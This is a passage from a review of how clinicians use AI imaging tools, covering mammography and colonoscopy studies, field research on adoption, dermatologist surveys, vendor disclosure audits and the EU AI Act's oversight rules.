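| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no additional false alarms. The trial met its goal of showing that the new procedure would cause at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, but it did not establish that the AI reduces them. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

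The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 11 fewer, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Most of the additional cancers were therefore not matched by a fall in interval cancers during the follow-up period. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, so those women gained time. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those does harm. The higher sensitivity does not show which kind is more common, because detecting either kind raises it. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main analyses included breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome.

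The trial also cannot show which part of the procedure produced the gain. The marks may have drawn attention to small tumours, but the scores could have helped on their own. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found cancer in about one in 14 with a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to act on a fainter suspicion when the score is 10 than when it is 7 or lower. Lång and colleagues intended this effect and write that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI".

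AI's advantage grew during the trial, from 20% more cancers detected in the first 80,000 women to 29% more overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and perhaps came to trust it more, though chance could also explain the change. Lång and colleagues warn that people may start to over-rely on the AI once studies show it to be safe.

All the readings took place at one Swedish site, with mammography machines from one manufacturer and one version of the software. Most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Another program's results varied considerably between manufacturers' machines, so a hospital with different equipment might not get the same figures.

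### The German study and its selection problem

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites in a study called PRAIM. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used that viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist. It raised an alert if the radiologist had called one of the most suspicious 1.5% unsuspicious.

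Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. Easy cases therefore accumulated in the AI group.

This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms carry the tag and contain no cancers, while the other 4,000 contain 60 cancers that radiologists would find with or without AI. If they use AI to read 90% of the tagged mammograms and half of the others, including half of the cancers, they find 30 cancers in 7,400 mammograms with AI, or 4.1 per 1,000. Without AI, they find 30 in 2,600, or 11.5 per 1,000. AI would seem to have cut detection by almost two-thirds even though it had no effect.

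Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of the problem. Under the new plan, they compared mammograms that had the same tag and were read by the same pair of radiologists, and gave the most weight to those that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
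| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (could be chance) |

Detection was higher with AI both before and after the adjustment, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls appeared only after it. A likely reason for this reversal is that radiologists who recall many women also used the AI viewer more often.

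The adjustment cannot correct for reasons that the researchers did not record. A radiologist might, for example, have opened an untagged mammogram in the AI viewer, noticed something difficult and moved to the software with the better zoom. Eisemann and colleagues checked for leftover bias by applying their method to a comparison that the AI could not have affected. They found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. MASAI is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. PRAIM adds evidence from 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine.

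### How often radiologists overrule the software

Both studies recorded some of the decisions in which radiologists disagreed with the AI. In MASAI, about the riskiest 1% of mammograms carried a special flag. Radiologists were told to recall the women with these mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

Among the first 80,000 women, the software flagged 490 mammograms. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer, and dismissed the other 301 flags. If none of the dismissed women had cancer, 354 flags were false alarms and the radiologists correctly rejected 85% of them. The true share could be lower, because some of the dismissed women may have had a cancer that appeared later. These radiologists did not automatically follow the software's strongest warnings.

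PRAIM's alert gives a clearer record, because it appeared only after the radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. It appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases (48%). In the experiment where veterinary radiologists answered before seeing the AI's output, they revised only about one in 20 of the answers that conflicted with it. PRAIM's software interrupted radiologists only over the cases it rated most suspicious and made them accept or reject each alert, which may explain much of the difference. Designers who want people to answer first therefore need not assume that they will ignore good advice afterwards.

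The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but another radiologist read each mammogram independently and might have caught some of them. Each of the 1,156 rejected alerts may have been a false alarm or a missed chance to detect cancer, and only follow-up of those women can show which.

Even among the most suspicious mammograms in a screening programme, most show no cancer. Override rates such as 61% in Sweden or 52% in Germany are therefore hard to interpret without the outcomes, and don't by themselves show distrust.

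### Unaided colonoscopy after months with AI

Using a tool may also change how well people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark growths in the colon. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

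Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Most of the doctors with enough cases to compare did worse in the second period. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous use of AI makes doctors less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

The main objection is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places with patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of unaided cases. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon. The study had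 no comparison centres that worked without AI during the same months, so nobody can separate the effect of AI from that of the suspension.

The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. A change in the patients would lower the rates both with and without AI. A loss of skill could do the same, because a doctor using AI must still steer the camera to the growths. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell the most, as expected if those rates were partly luck.

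Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, accept the decline but interpret it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less time practising tasks the tool does reliably and attend to other parts of the job. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the tool off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

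If their hypothesis is right, randomised trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI would also overstate the AI's benefit, because the doctors' unaided work would have declined. MASAI shows no obvious sign of this. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, and the detection rate in the group without AI was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as the programme's rate when the researchers planned the trial. However, two people read each of those mammograms, which could hide a small decline in either reader's performance.

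### When the operator makes the image

In ultrasound, unlike mammography, the person who receives the prediction also produces the image. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* describes a live test in which 20 people, from medical students to experienced physicians, each scanned the same five volunteers with lumps in the thyroid. They classified each lump, ran a commercial AI tool on it and could then revise their classification. The resulting advice on whether to do a biopsy was 69.8% accurate before they used the AI and 69.2% accurate after.

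The tool's accuracy averaged 71.3%, barely better than the operators', so they had little to gain from copying it. With the same patients and software, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. These operators would have learned little from a published accuracy figure about how reliable the tool was when they used it themselves.

The test included only five patients, one of whom had cancer, so it cannot show whether such tools help in general. But it includes a step that experiments with stored images leave out. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, also distinguish reader experiments from live scanning, and they note that one well-known estimate of how many biopsies AI could prevent came from a simulation, not an observed reduction.

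### Why screening trials show gains while planted errors do harm

Wrong predictions misled many readers in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the NHS experiment by Taib and colleagues, yet the screening trials found more cancers overall. Readers who use a tool may overlook more of the few cancers it misses, but this loss can be smaller than the gain on the rest, and PRAIM's counts suggest that it was smaller there.

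Among women whose mammograms the software had tagged "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women when at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did. The rate was about 45% lower with the viewer (0.13 versus 0.23 per 1,000), a drop similar to the one among NHS readers for cancers that their tool missed. At the rate without the viewer, radiologists would have found 36 such cancers in the AI group, so the apparent loss is 16. Accepted alerts led to 204 diagnoses in the AI group. Even if the other radiologist would have caught many of those, the gain could easily exceed the loss.

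This comparison is only suggestive, because the difference between 20 and 25 cancers in groups of these sizes could be chance and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more of the tagged women when they used the AI viewer (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't fit the simple explanation that the tag stopped them from looking.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists doing routine screening rarely found cancer in mammograms that the AI had scored low. Among the first 80,000 women, they found six cancers in the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, so a radiologist who read only these would find about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year.

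These counts leave out cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by Norwegian screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. The software therefore misses more cancers than the 87.1% figure suggests, though some interval cancers were probably not yet visible on the mammogram.

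A second reader can also limit the harm from a wrong prediction. For 59% of the AI-supported mammograms in PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other could not see its output. Suppose a wrong prediction lowers one reader's chance of finding a cancer from 71% to 39%, while a colleague without AI stays at 71%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it falls from 92% to 82%, compared with a 32-point drop for the first reader alone. In practice, readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so a colleague would help less than this.

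In the MASAI trial, only one person read each mammogram with a score below 10, the group in which the AI was most likely to have missed something. Second readers therefore cannot be the reason the trial found no overall harm from those misses. The low number of cancers in that group, along with the gains elsewhere, is a better explanation.

Finally, the trials used AI to organise the work as well as to advise. Sending high-scoring mammograms to two radiologists can improve detection even if the score sways neither of them. Triage can also reduce the workload. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that estimated from past cases that having radiologists read only the high-risk scans would reduce reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Leaving the other scans to the AI removes the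 risk that a radiologist will over-rely on it when reading them, but also means that no radiologist can correct its misses.

Some programmes hide the AI's output from the first readers, so a wrong prediction cannot bias their reading. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and any mammogram above a set score went to a joint discussion. But Hernström and colleagues report that two studies that added AI to a single radiologist's reading found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% in MASAI. They suggest that showing radiologists the scores and marks while they read may partly account for MASAI's larger gain, though the software also differed. Hiding the AI's output may therefore prevent some harm but also lose some benefit.

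A clinic where one radiologist reads every image with a tool that only gives advice has neither triage nor a second reader. The planted-error experiments resemble these conditions more closely than the trials do, although they greatly exaggerate how often the tool is wrong. To test whether the AI's misses harm patients in such clinics, researchers could randomly assign images to be read with or without the tool, then compare interval cancers among patients whose images the tool scored low. They would need very many patients because these cancers are rare.

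## Observation, interviews and surveys: why professionals adopt or set aside a tool

In a trial such as MASAI, the research protocol determines who works with the AI. In ordinary practice, a hospital decides whether to buy a tool, and its staff decide how much attention to give it. Researchers study the reasons for these decisions by watching people at work, interviewing them or sending out questionnaires. Observers see what people do, but only at a few sites. Questionnaires reach more people, but they record only what people report about themselves, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

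A common view is that professionals hold back from using decision-support tools because they cannot see how the tools reach their results. *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues, 2024), for example, attributes the slow adoption of machine learning in clinics to its lack of transparency. If opacity were the main obstacle, professionals should respond similarly to equally opaque tools.

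### Three departments in one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) describe ten months of fieldwork at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside, starting in January 2019. They watched 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Chest radiologists had a tool that circled possible nodules (small lumps) on CT scans of the lungs. Breast radiologists had one that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Paediatric radiologists had one that estimated a child's "bone age", a measure of how mature the skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand.

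All three tools used neural networks, had good published results and did not explain their results to users. Radiologists in every department made their own judgment before considering the AI's result, and in most cases the two differed. The disagreement usually left them less certain. One breast radiologist could not understand why the tool had marked some flecks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her.

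Only the chest radiologists regularly considered the AI's results in their final diagnoses. When the tool marked something unexpected, they zoomed in, changed the contrast and looked at the same place on older scans. They also scrolled through neighbouring slices, where a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next but a nodule ends abruptly. One radiologist investigated three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices". They helped the radiologists decide whether a spot was a nodule, though they did not reveal how the model worked.

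Breast radiologists mostly glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them. Paediatric radiologists compared the X-ray with the textbook pictures again, found nothing new and usually kept their own answer.

| | Lung nodules | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Circles on a CT scan | Shapes on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| Radiologists' uncertainty before seeing it | High | High | Lower |
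| Ways to check a surprising result | Scroll through slices, change contrast, compare older scans | Zoom in, compare older images and patient records | Look again at one X-ray and a textbook |
| Workload | High, but radiologists thought checking worth the time | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight bone ages a day, among 40–50 other cases |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, and often revise | Dismiss the AI's result | Keep their own answer |

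The tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only one department used its tool's results. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that it also matters whether a tool reduces uncertainty, how much time people have and how far they can investigate with their other equipment. The three departments differed in all these ways, so the study cannot show which mattered most. But the contrast between the lung and bone tools fits Fok and Weld's theory that people benefit from advice they can verify. A radiologist can check a circle on a CT scan by looking inside it, but she has no similar way to check a bone-age estimate of "11 years 8 months".

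The chest radiologists may also have found their tool useful more often. One of them remarked that almost everyone has nodules, so the tool had many chances to point out one she had missed. Cancers are much rarer on mammograms. At the Swedish rate of about five per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 100 screening mammograms a day would see a cancer about every second day, and she would find most of them without help. If a tool wrongly marks one image in five, each examination has four images and errors are independent, 59% of patients will have at least one false mark (1 − 0.8⁴). A breast radiologist could dismiss hundreds of marks before one helped her.

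Radiologists and the bone-age tool could disagree about a child's bone age but agree on whether it was normal. In published tests, the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, yet at Urbanside its estimated ages roughly matched theirs only about a third of the time. If the normal range for a child runs from 8 to 12 years, for example, a radiologist who estimates 9 and a tool that estimates 10 years 4 months both place the child within it. Some of the disagreements that troubled radiologists may therefore have made no difference to the patient. The radiologists worked in whole years, so rounding the tool's output might have prevented some of the friction, even without any explanation of how the tool reached its estimates.

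The study has no data on patients' long-term health, so it cannot show whether the departments that ignored their tools were wrong. In one case, a breast radiologist ordered more imaging for a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign a week later. Following the tool would have spared that patient the extra imaging, but in another patient an unmarked spot might be a cancer the tool had missed.

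### Eye screening in Thai clinics

While radiologists at Urbanside had to decide what to do with unexpected results, nurses in Thailand often received no result at all. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics trying out a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The nurses normally photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for an answer that the AI could in principle give in less than ten minutes.

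In practice, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had designed it to refuse poor-quality photographs to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse complained that a slow connection had let them screen only ten patients in two hours.

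An accuracy figure for the accepted images leaves all this out. If a system is right on 90% of the images it accepts but rejects 21%, it gives a correct answer for only 71 of every 100. Rejecting images is a form of selective prediction. In the experiments on hidden predictions, clinicians could make the diagnosis themselves, but under the Thai protocol a patient whose image was rejected had to make another journey.

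The researchers responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This removed some unnecessary trips without making the model more accurate or easier to understand.

A system can be accurate and still frustrate the people who use it. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease in Thailand's national screening programme. Of the 7,651 patients in the analysis, 31.5% were referred, for reasons including unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as signs of disease.

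Beede and colleagues report that the nurses hoped the tool would help them get better at reading the images themselves and convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Whether doctors respect the tool may matter more for convincing them than whether anyone can explain it.

The clinics were taking part in a research project, so the fieldwork shows what helped and hindered the nurses but not whether the clinics would have bought the system or kept using it. Google says in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that its eye-disease tool, ARDA, has been used to screen over 200,000 patients. That is a large roll-out, but the figure does not measure how often staff acted on the results.

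### What users of a bird app wanted to know

Merlin, an app with over a million downloads, identifies birds from photographs or sound recordings, and people use it by choice. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 of its active users in the summer of 2022. The participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to professional ornithologists, and 11 used the app several times a week.

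Participants considered the bird-identification app trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they still checked its identifications and accepted only some of them. The researchers also asked whether they would use it when more was at stake, such as when a vet needed to know a sick bird's species to choose a treatment, or when a game-show contestant could win or lose money. Participants decided against using the app in some of these high-stakes situations. Their general trust in the app therefore did not determine whether they accepted a particular identification or used the app for a particular purpose.

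Kim and colleagues also question what many trust questionnaires measure. They follow definitions in which trust requires having something to lose. If participants in an experiment lose nothing when the AI is wrong, their ratings measure confidence rather than trust. This is another reason to be careful about using such ratings to predict what professionals will do.

In the same interviews, reported in *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), all the participants wanted practical information that would help them get better results from the app. Those who knew a lot about AI or were especially interested in birds also wanted more technical detail. Participants said they would use explanations to decide when to trust an identification, learn to recognise birds themselves, supply better photographs and recordings, and give developers useful feedback. Most experiments on explanations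 test whether people can judge if a single prediction is right, but most of these uses go beyond that.

The researchers then showed participants four kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar examples, named features, and comparisons between parts of the bird and typical parts of a species. Participants preferred the last two, which resembled the way people explain an identification. But the explanations were mock-ups, because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model. In the earlier HIVE experiments, explanations that compared parts of images did not reliably help lay people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The interviews are good evidence of which explanations users want, but they do not show that those explanations would improve users' decisions.

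The interviews show that people will regularly use an image-reading tool that does not explain its answers. The app does display example photographs and recordings of the birds it suggests, which users can compare with their own. Because the researchers recruited only active users, the interviews cannot show why other people gave up on the app or never tried it.

### How many dermatologists and radiologists use AI

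Karampinis, Zoumpourli and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 300 dermatologists in 13 countries between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 184 (61.33%) said they had used AI in clinical practice, but far fewer had used tools designed to read skin images.

| Type of AI | Number of users | Share of all 300 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots such as ChatGPT | 107 | 36% |
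| Mobile apps | 62 | 21% |
| Specialised clinical systems, such as lesion-classification software | 36 | 12% |

The numbers add up to more than 184 because some people used several types. Between 12% and a third of respondents used a purpose-built image-reading tool. The higher figure assumes that every mobile app in the survey read images and that nobody used both an app and a specialised system. Some dermatologists also upload photographs to general AI platforms, but the survey has no separate count of them.

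The sample was not random. The researchers chose countries where they knew dermatologists and emailed the invitations. Of those invited, 68% replied, which implies about 441 invitations. The share of AI users among everyone invited could range from 42%, if none of those who didn't reply had used AI, to 74%, if all of them had. This range applies only to the researchers' contacts. The researchers acknowledge that their background in skin cancer may have influenced the answers.

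The figures for individual countries are even less reliable. Nigeria had the lowest reported use, at 31%, but that is only five of 16 people. Differences between countries could be due to chance.

Karampinis and colleagues compare their result with earlier surveys in which 15% of dermatologists (in 2020) and 43.4% (in 2025) reported using AI, and they see a continuing rise. Use has very probably grown, but the surveys questioned different groups, and ChatGPT did not exist in 2020. Much of the increase may come from dermatologists asking a chatbot about treatments, which is different from relying on software to classify a mole.

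As a rough comparison in radiology, 54% of respondents to the background survey in the study by Yu and colleagues had used AI tools before. They had all agreed to take part in an experiment with AI, so they may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Neither survey shows how often people used the tools or whether the results changed their decisions.

### The barriers people name

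The dermatologists rated four concerns on a scale from 1 to 5. Lack of regulation and standards scored highest, at 3.66, followed by ethical issues (3.58), unclear law (3.54) and the reliability of predictions (3.36). Karampinis and colleagues conclude that regulatory and ethical barriers, not technical limitations, are holding AI back in dermatology.

The survey does not support such a strong conclusion. The scores are close together, and the list of concerns did not include opacity, cost or the difficulty of fitting a tool into daily work. Respondents also rated how much each issue concerned them, which is different from saying why they do not use AI. If these concerns were stopping people from using AI, non-users should have rated them higher than users did. But the two groups' ratings differed measurably on only one statement, about AI's value for teaching.

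Other evidence suggests that cost matters. Among dermatologists with more than 20 years of experience, specialised clinical systems were the most common type of AI, while junior colleagues mostly used chatbots. The researchers think this is because older dermatologists can better afford the equipment, though they did not ask about income or prices.

Professionals may also be less willing to use a tool if they doubt its accuracy for their own patients. Karampinis and colleagues point out that a tool trained mainly on images of lighter skin may perform worse on darker skin, and that this can reduce confidence among dermatologists whose patients are mostly dark-skinned.

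Before building a tool, Shulha and colleagues asked seven physicians about adoption in focus groups. The physicians discussed three possible tools, which would screen for COVID-19 from written notes, predict its severity from chest X-rays, or predict long COVID. They strongly disapproved of the screening tool because written records can be wrong or incomplete, and they thought long COVID was still too poorly defined. They preferred the X-ray tool because they knew and trusted that kind of image and thought an early warning would be useful. Their main reasons for choosing among the tools were the quality of the data and the usefulness of the result.

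### What people say and what they do

Stated attitudes predicted behaviour poorly in several of these studies. Urbanside's paediatric radiologists were enthusiastic about the bone-age tool when it arrived but rarely changed their answers because of it. In the dermatology survey, respondents under 40 were more sceptical of AI's reliability than older ones, yet they were just as likely to have used it.

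Karampinis and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 73% of dermatologists said that if they suspected cancer and an AI called the lesion benign, they would be no less likely to do a biopsy. The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gives reason to doubt that confidence, because radiologists missed many more cancers when software had wrongly called the X-rays "normal". The experiment tested a different profession on different images, but people who expect to resist false reassurance may not notice when it affects them.

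Researchers often measure attitudes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those 57 used self-reports such as questionnaires.

Records of use avoid this problem but can mislead because viewing a result is not the same as relying on it. A log at Urbanside would have shown radiologists in all three departments viewing the AI's results, including the breast radiologists who ignored most of them.

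Records are more informative when people can choose whether to use a tool for each case. The German screening study PRAIM gave radiologists this choice. At least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 59% of the mammograms that the software had tagged "normal", as calculated from the study's counts. Some radiologists went back to their usual software because the viewer's zoom function was poor, which is a serious fault when looking for tiny specks of calcium. Few questionnaires would list this as a barrier to adopting AI.

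### Does opacity hold back adoption?

The best evidence for the claim comes from people's complaints. Radiologists in all three Urbanside departments were frustrated that they could not find out why the AI disagreed with them. The physicians who tried the prototype built by Shulha and colleagues liked its explanation, an overlay showing the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to the risk score. But the researchers only interviewed them and did not measure whether the overlay made anyone more likely to use the prototype in practice.

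People and organisations have also adopted many tools that do not explain their results. Lebovitz and colleagues report that US breast-imaging centres bought AI tools widely after the government required insurers in 2003 to pay for their use. Buyers had a financial reason to adopt the software whether or not radiologists understood it. But buying a tool did not guarantee that radiologists would rely on it, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside showed.

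Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, give examples from their own work in data visualisation. One of their groups uses a neural network that outlines cells, and never checked how well it had been validated because it works reasonably well for their needs. Several organisations wanted to use another of the group's models, which finds regions of interest in microscope images, months before the group had finished validating it. For a medical prediction system, the researchers built a gallery of similar patients to explain each result. People who had helped develop the system liked the gallery, but wider audiences did not use it or see its value. These are anecdotes in an article arguing that over-reliance is a growing problem, so they may not be typical.

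Opacity therefore does not generally seem to prevent adoption. It probably matters more once a tool is in use, when a prediction contradicts the user's judgement and she has no other way to check it, as happened with the paediatric radiologists. The breast radiologists had ways to check but thought most marks were not worth the time, so explanations would have helped them only by making checking quicker. A more accurate tool with fewer false marks might have helped them more.

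None of these studies compared how much people used the same tool with and without explanations. Urbanside could have done so, because heat maps were technically possible for the bone-age model but the hospital had not installed them. A heat map might have shown the radiologists whether the model was looking at the wrist or the fingers, as they had wondered, though it would not have explained why the model estimated an age of 11 years 8 months. The hospital could have shown heat maps for a random half of the X-rays and compared how often radiologists changed their estimates with and without them. It would also have needed an independent panel to judge whether the changes were improvements, since explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong predictions.

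## What makers disclose and what the law requires them to disclose

Hospitals have bought many tools that do not explain their predictions. To choose well among such tools, a hospital needs to know how each one was tested and where it fails, and much of this information comes from the maker. Researchers have searched websites, papers and public databases, using a checklist, to measure how much of this information makers publish. These audits show what an outsider can find, but not whether the published information is true or what makers tell customers privately.

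### Fourteen products and 55 questions

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, audited 14 radiology products with a CE mark, which makers need to sell a device in the EU. All were listed in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class for software whose errors could cause serious harm. The researchers used published guidelines to draw up 55 questions, such as where the training images came from and whether accuracy differed between patient groups.

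One researcher spent up to ten minutes on each maker's website and searched a product register, the EU's device database and open-access papers with an author from the company. Each answer scored 1 point if it was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing. The totals ranged from 3.5 points (6.4%) to 33.5 (60.9%), with a median of 29.1%. Vara, the breast-screening software in the German PRAIM study, scored highest. The four products without a qualifying paper scored 11.8% or less.

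| Information | Products with at least some of it public (out of 14) |
|---|---|
| Type of image and type of output | 14 |
| Accuracy results | 10 |
| Where the training images came from | 5 |
| Accuracy in different patient groups | 5 |
| Accuracy at different hospitals | 4 |
| Makes of scanner behind the training images | 2 |
| Accuracy with different makes of scanner | 1 |
| Harm that a wrong prediction could cause | 1 |
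| Analysis of how certain the predictions are | 0 |
| How the maker monitors the product for bias | 0 |

Only half of the products came with any published warning about where they might not work well. Six gave users explanations of their predictions, but only one maker had published a test of whether the explanations marked the right place.

The missing information about scanners matters because a product's results can vary widely between makes of machine, as they did for the mammography software described earlier. For 13 of the 14 products, a buyer could not have learned from the maker's public documents whether results would vary in this way.

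A low score does not mean that a product is bad. Every question counts equally, so a maker gains as much by describing patients' consent as by publishing accuracy results. The audit also left out papers without a company author, which may be the ones a buyer should trust most. It dates from January 2023, when makers did not yet have to list products in the EU database. Only four of the 14 products were listed. One of those entries warned that the product should only assist diagnosis, and the other three had no warning.

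### How many products have published studies

Two larger reviews counted scientific papers, including independent ones. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 CE-marked products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) updated the review under the same main title. By March 2023 the market had grown to 173 products, and 66% had at least one paper.

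Part of this improvement comes from products that had been on sale longer. Of the 85 products in both reviews, 81% had a paper by 2023. Based on the published percentages, only about half of the 88 newly listed products did.

Antonissen and colleagues also sorted the papers by what they measured. The lower levels cover technical performance and the model's accuracy. The higher levels cover whether radiologists diagnose better with the tool, whether treatment changes, whether patients benefit and what the tool costs. Only 31% of products had any evidence at the higher levels, up from 18% in 2020. For the other 69%, a buyer could find an accuracy figure at best, and no evidence of what happens when people use the tool. The search ended before the main results of the MASAI and PRAIM screening studies appeared, but those concern only two products.

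Makers must submit clinical evidence to obtain a CE mark, but Antonissen and colleagues note that this evidence is not public. Some of the information buyers lack therefore already exists. A hospital can ask for it before signing a contract, and would learn something even from a refusal.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI tool as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must certify. This covers most diagnostic software that reads images. The Act also classes some uses as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from security footage against a database.

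Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks. Makers must describe the training data and the system's performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore leaves makers some discretion over two of the items they most often left out in the audit.

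These instructions are also for the organisations that use a system, not for the public, so a hospital comparing ten tools may have to request them from each maker.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues knew what a hidden prediction meant and still missed more disease. Article 14 does not require makers to measure how often users accept the system's wrong predictions.

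For remote biometric identification, Article 14 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police and border authorities. Two officers who both see the software's proposed match before comparing the faces may make the same mistake, so the two-person check could protect people less than two independent comparisons would.

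### When the duties apply, and to which products

None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

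| Type of system | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

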